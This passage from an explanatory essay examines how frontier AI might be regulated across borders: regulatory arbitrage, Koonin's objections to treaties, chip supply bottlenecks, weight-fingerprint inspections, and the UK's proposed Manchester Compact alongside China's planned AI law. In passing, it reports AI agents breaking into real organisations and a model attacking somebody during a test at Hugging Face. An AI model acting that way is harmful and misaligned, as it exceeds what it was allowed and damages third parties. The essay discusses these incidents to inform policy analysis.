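After a model is released, governments still have some influence over the computers that run it. A trillion-parameter model is too big for an ordinary laptop, so most criminals would have to rent a server with several expensive chips or break into one. Governments could require server companies to check who their customers are. That would inconvenience the gang in the example, but it wouldn't stop the gang from running a smaller model on its own machines.

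### Moving to a country with lighter rules

A developer may avoid one country's rules by doing the regulated work in a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the stricter one, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Google did this when it scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence, and then showed excerpts to readers in Europe. An AI company could similarly train or test a model outside the EU and then sell it within the EU.

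Lancieri and colleagues describe the contest between a government and a company as a game with three steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate an activity on its own territory.
2. The company complies, moves the activity abroad or leaves the market.
3. If the company has moved, the government either tolerates this or extends its law to cover what the company does abroad.

The third step affects the second, because a company that expects the government to extend its law has less reason to move. Lancieri and colleagues don't use equations, but a simple inequality captures the company's choice. Let C be the cost of complying, M the cost of moving, F the fine, and q the probability that the government detects the evasion and collects the fine. A company that cares only about money moves if:

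M + qF < C

Suppose complying with a law costs a company €50 million and moving abroad costs €10 million. If the law stops at the border, the chance q that the company has to pay a fine after moving is zero, so it moves. The government then extends the law abroad and sets a fine of €100 million. If the company thinks q is 60%, moving costs an expected €70 million, so it complies. If it thinks q is 30%, moving costs an expected €40 million, so it still moves. Besides extending the law, the government therefore needs a way to get evidence and money from abroad, or q will stay low.

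Evasion is relatively rare, according to Lancieri and colleagues, partly because companies foresee the government's response. It is also harder for a company with large physical assets in the regulating country, because the government can seize them. By this reasoning, a frontier AI developer with huge data centres is less mobile than an online casino, even though both sell services over the internet.

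A small country may attract companies with light rules, keeping the jobs and taxes while its neighbours bear the risks. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which has a history of low taxes and light regulation. They say this prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. If many governments respond by extending their laws abroad, a company may face conflicting orders.

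Sometimes such conflicts don't arise because companies adopt a large market's rule everywhere, which is called the Brussels effect. For instance, Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI regulation will follow this pattern, since governments care far more about leading in AI than about charger standards. They expect mostly separate national rules, with occasional cooperation between friendly countries.

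Security rules may work somewhat better than this forecast suggests, because a company that has isolated its hacking tests properly for one regulator has little reason to isolate them badly elsewhere. Countries also have more similar preferences on security than on speech or copyright, where companies have to choose between opposing demands. Most governments want to keep foreign models from breaking into their hospitals.

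### The argument that frontier AI can't be regulated internationally

Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders. But he thinks international rules on developing more capable models face three obstacles.

One difficulty is verifying that other countries keep their promises. Making nuclear weapons takes rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can often see. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI is harder still, because training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

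Another obstacle is national self-interest. In Koonin's view, countries keep agreements when the sacrifice is small and break them when it is large, as many have done with climate targets. A country that gave up more capable AI would lose military power as well as money. He adds that democracies would have to comply openly, while closed governments could cheat, so a treaty might mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

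The last obstacle he describes is that AI does a lot of good. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without making their citizens' daily lives worse, but limits on AI could slow drug development and worsen medical diagnosis. Voters might not put up with that for long.

Chatham House, a British think tank, sees obstacles to a treaty in both of the leading AI countries. The United States has little reason to limit its own companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Chatham House expects lasting rules only after a crisis makes it clear that doing nothing is worse than cooperating.

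This year offers some evidence on that prediction. AI agents broke into real organisations, and attackers used similar tools against governments, but no binding international agreement has followed. Perhaps the damage was too small to count as a crisis. However, the US government is now less reluctant to intervene than Chatham House's description implies. In June it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

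Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan. Governments would have to write rules within weeks, with little agreement on what had happened, and any dangerous model weights already published would remain available.

### Chips, customers and inspections

Koonin is right that nobody can detect a small training run, but his example is far from the frontier. Using the EU's formula from earlier, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, that run needs about 2,000 chips for 90 days, while a run at California's threshold of 10^26 needs about 32,000. Newer chips are faster, but the most capable models also use more computing. Tens of thousands of chips would not fit in a bedroom, one of the places Koonin suggests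 a laboratory could be.

Few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia leads in designing them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in plants that few others know how to build. According to Chatham House, a few cloud companies also supply much of the infrastructure. AI development therefore has physical bottlenecks, contrary to what Koonin says, and the governments that control them can bargain with everyone else. These bottlenecks may not last. Lancieri and colleagues expect the shortage of chips to be easier to solve than the shortage of good training data, and any country cut off from chips has a strong reason to make its own.

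Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for, so an agreement would also need inspections. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a detailed record of its declared training runs, and inspectors would check whether fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched that record. They could do the matching on computers that both sides trust, which would keep the weights secret and might meet part of China's objection.

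The inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip, because each additional check raises their chance of finding a violation. If a country has a million chips and 32,000 of them are being used to break the agreement, 100 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.968^100) of finding at least one. But this assumes that the inspectors know about every chip and that nobody has tampered with the recording. The sample would never include chips that a government bought secretly. Even perfect inspections of training wouldn't detect a model attacking somebody during a test, as happened to Hugging Face.

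The argument from self-interest is more persuasive, but access to chips and customers can change a country's interests. Koonin himself says that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded where the United States and its allies put sustained pressure on particular states. A group of countries could offer chips, cloud services and customers only to countries that accept inspections. This would work much better on a small country hoping to attract AI companies than on China or the United States.

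Koonin also compares AI labs with banks, which have to obey their supervisors because they need a charter and access to the central bank. He thinks a lab that disliked its supervisor could relocate or publish its model. Relocating is hard for a company that needs tens of thousands of chips and wealthy customers. Publishing the weights would be easy, but it would give the company's main product to its competitors.

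Koonin's three obstacles are formidable if an agreement aims to stop countries from building more capable models. They matter less for a rule requiring developers to isolate hacking tests and warn foreign victims, because complying is fairly cheap and doesn't slow down drug research. Such a rule is also easier to verify, since victims can often produce evidence of a break-in.

Koonin does favour narrow agreements, such as ones against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He mentions another Hoover paper in which the historian Niall Ferguson, who agrees with him about the danger but not the remedy, calls for the United States and China to negotiate AI arms control.

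### What London and Beijing have proposed

The main proposal for a wider agreement comes from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he offered Britain as an honest broker in September. On 30 November, he called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

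The compact has four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of criminals' hands. The aims are sensible but so far contain no deadline, threshold or penalty. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

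Even a signed compact might not bind anyone, because G20 agreements are normally political promises that each country has to turn into law. Britain hasn't done so yet, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This could help keep British rules in line with other countries', but British developers may wait for an agreement that is never reached.

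Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, lists the obstacles to cooperation on AI as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreement within the British government and a tight schedule. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. That precedent supports Chatham House's view that cooperation follows a crisis. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could lead but needed the United States and China to take part.

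China is working on its own AI law and its own international AI body. In Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an official of the national planning agency promises faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle. Caixin says China has no unified national AI law yet, and gives no date or penalties for the planned one. On 6 November, Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), which doesn't give the agreement's terms.

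| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with no formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic announced | Providers must follow its rules in the EU or risk fines and loss of market access |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Nothing yet, and probably only political promises if countries sign |
| China's AI law | Planned | Nothing yet, though existing Chinese rules on AI still apply |
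| World AI Cooperation Organization | Ratified by China | Unclear without its terms |

China's law could matter more than the compact if it covers the release of open-weight models, because Chinese companies make the best ones and Beijing can easily punish companies at home. But China also presents the models' worldwide popularity as an achievement, so it may not want to slow their spread.

Britain could make the compact more useful by including a few promises that other governments can check. For instance, each country could run an office that answers foreign investigators at any hour and can order a server company to preserve its logs the same day. No one would have to reveal a model's weights or stop training a model. The hospital's police could find out within a day whether the other country had kept its promise.
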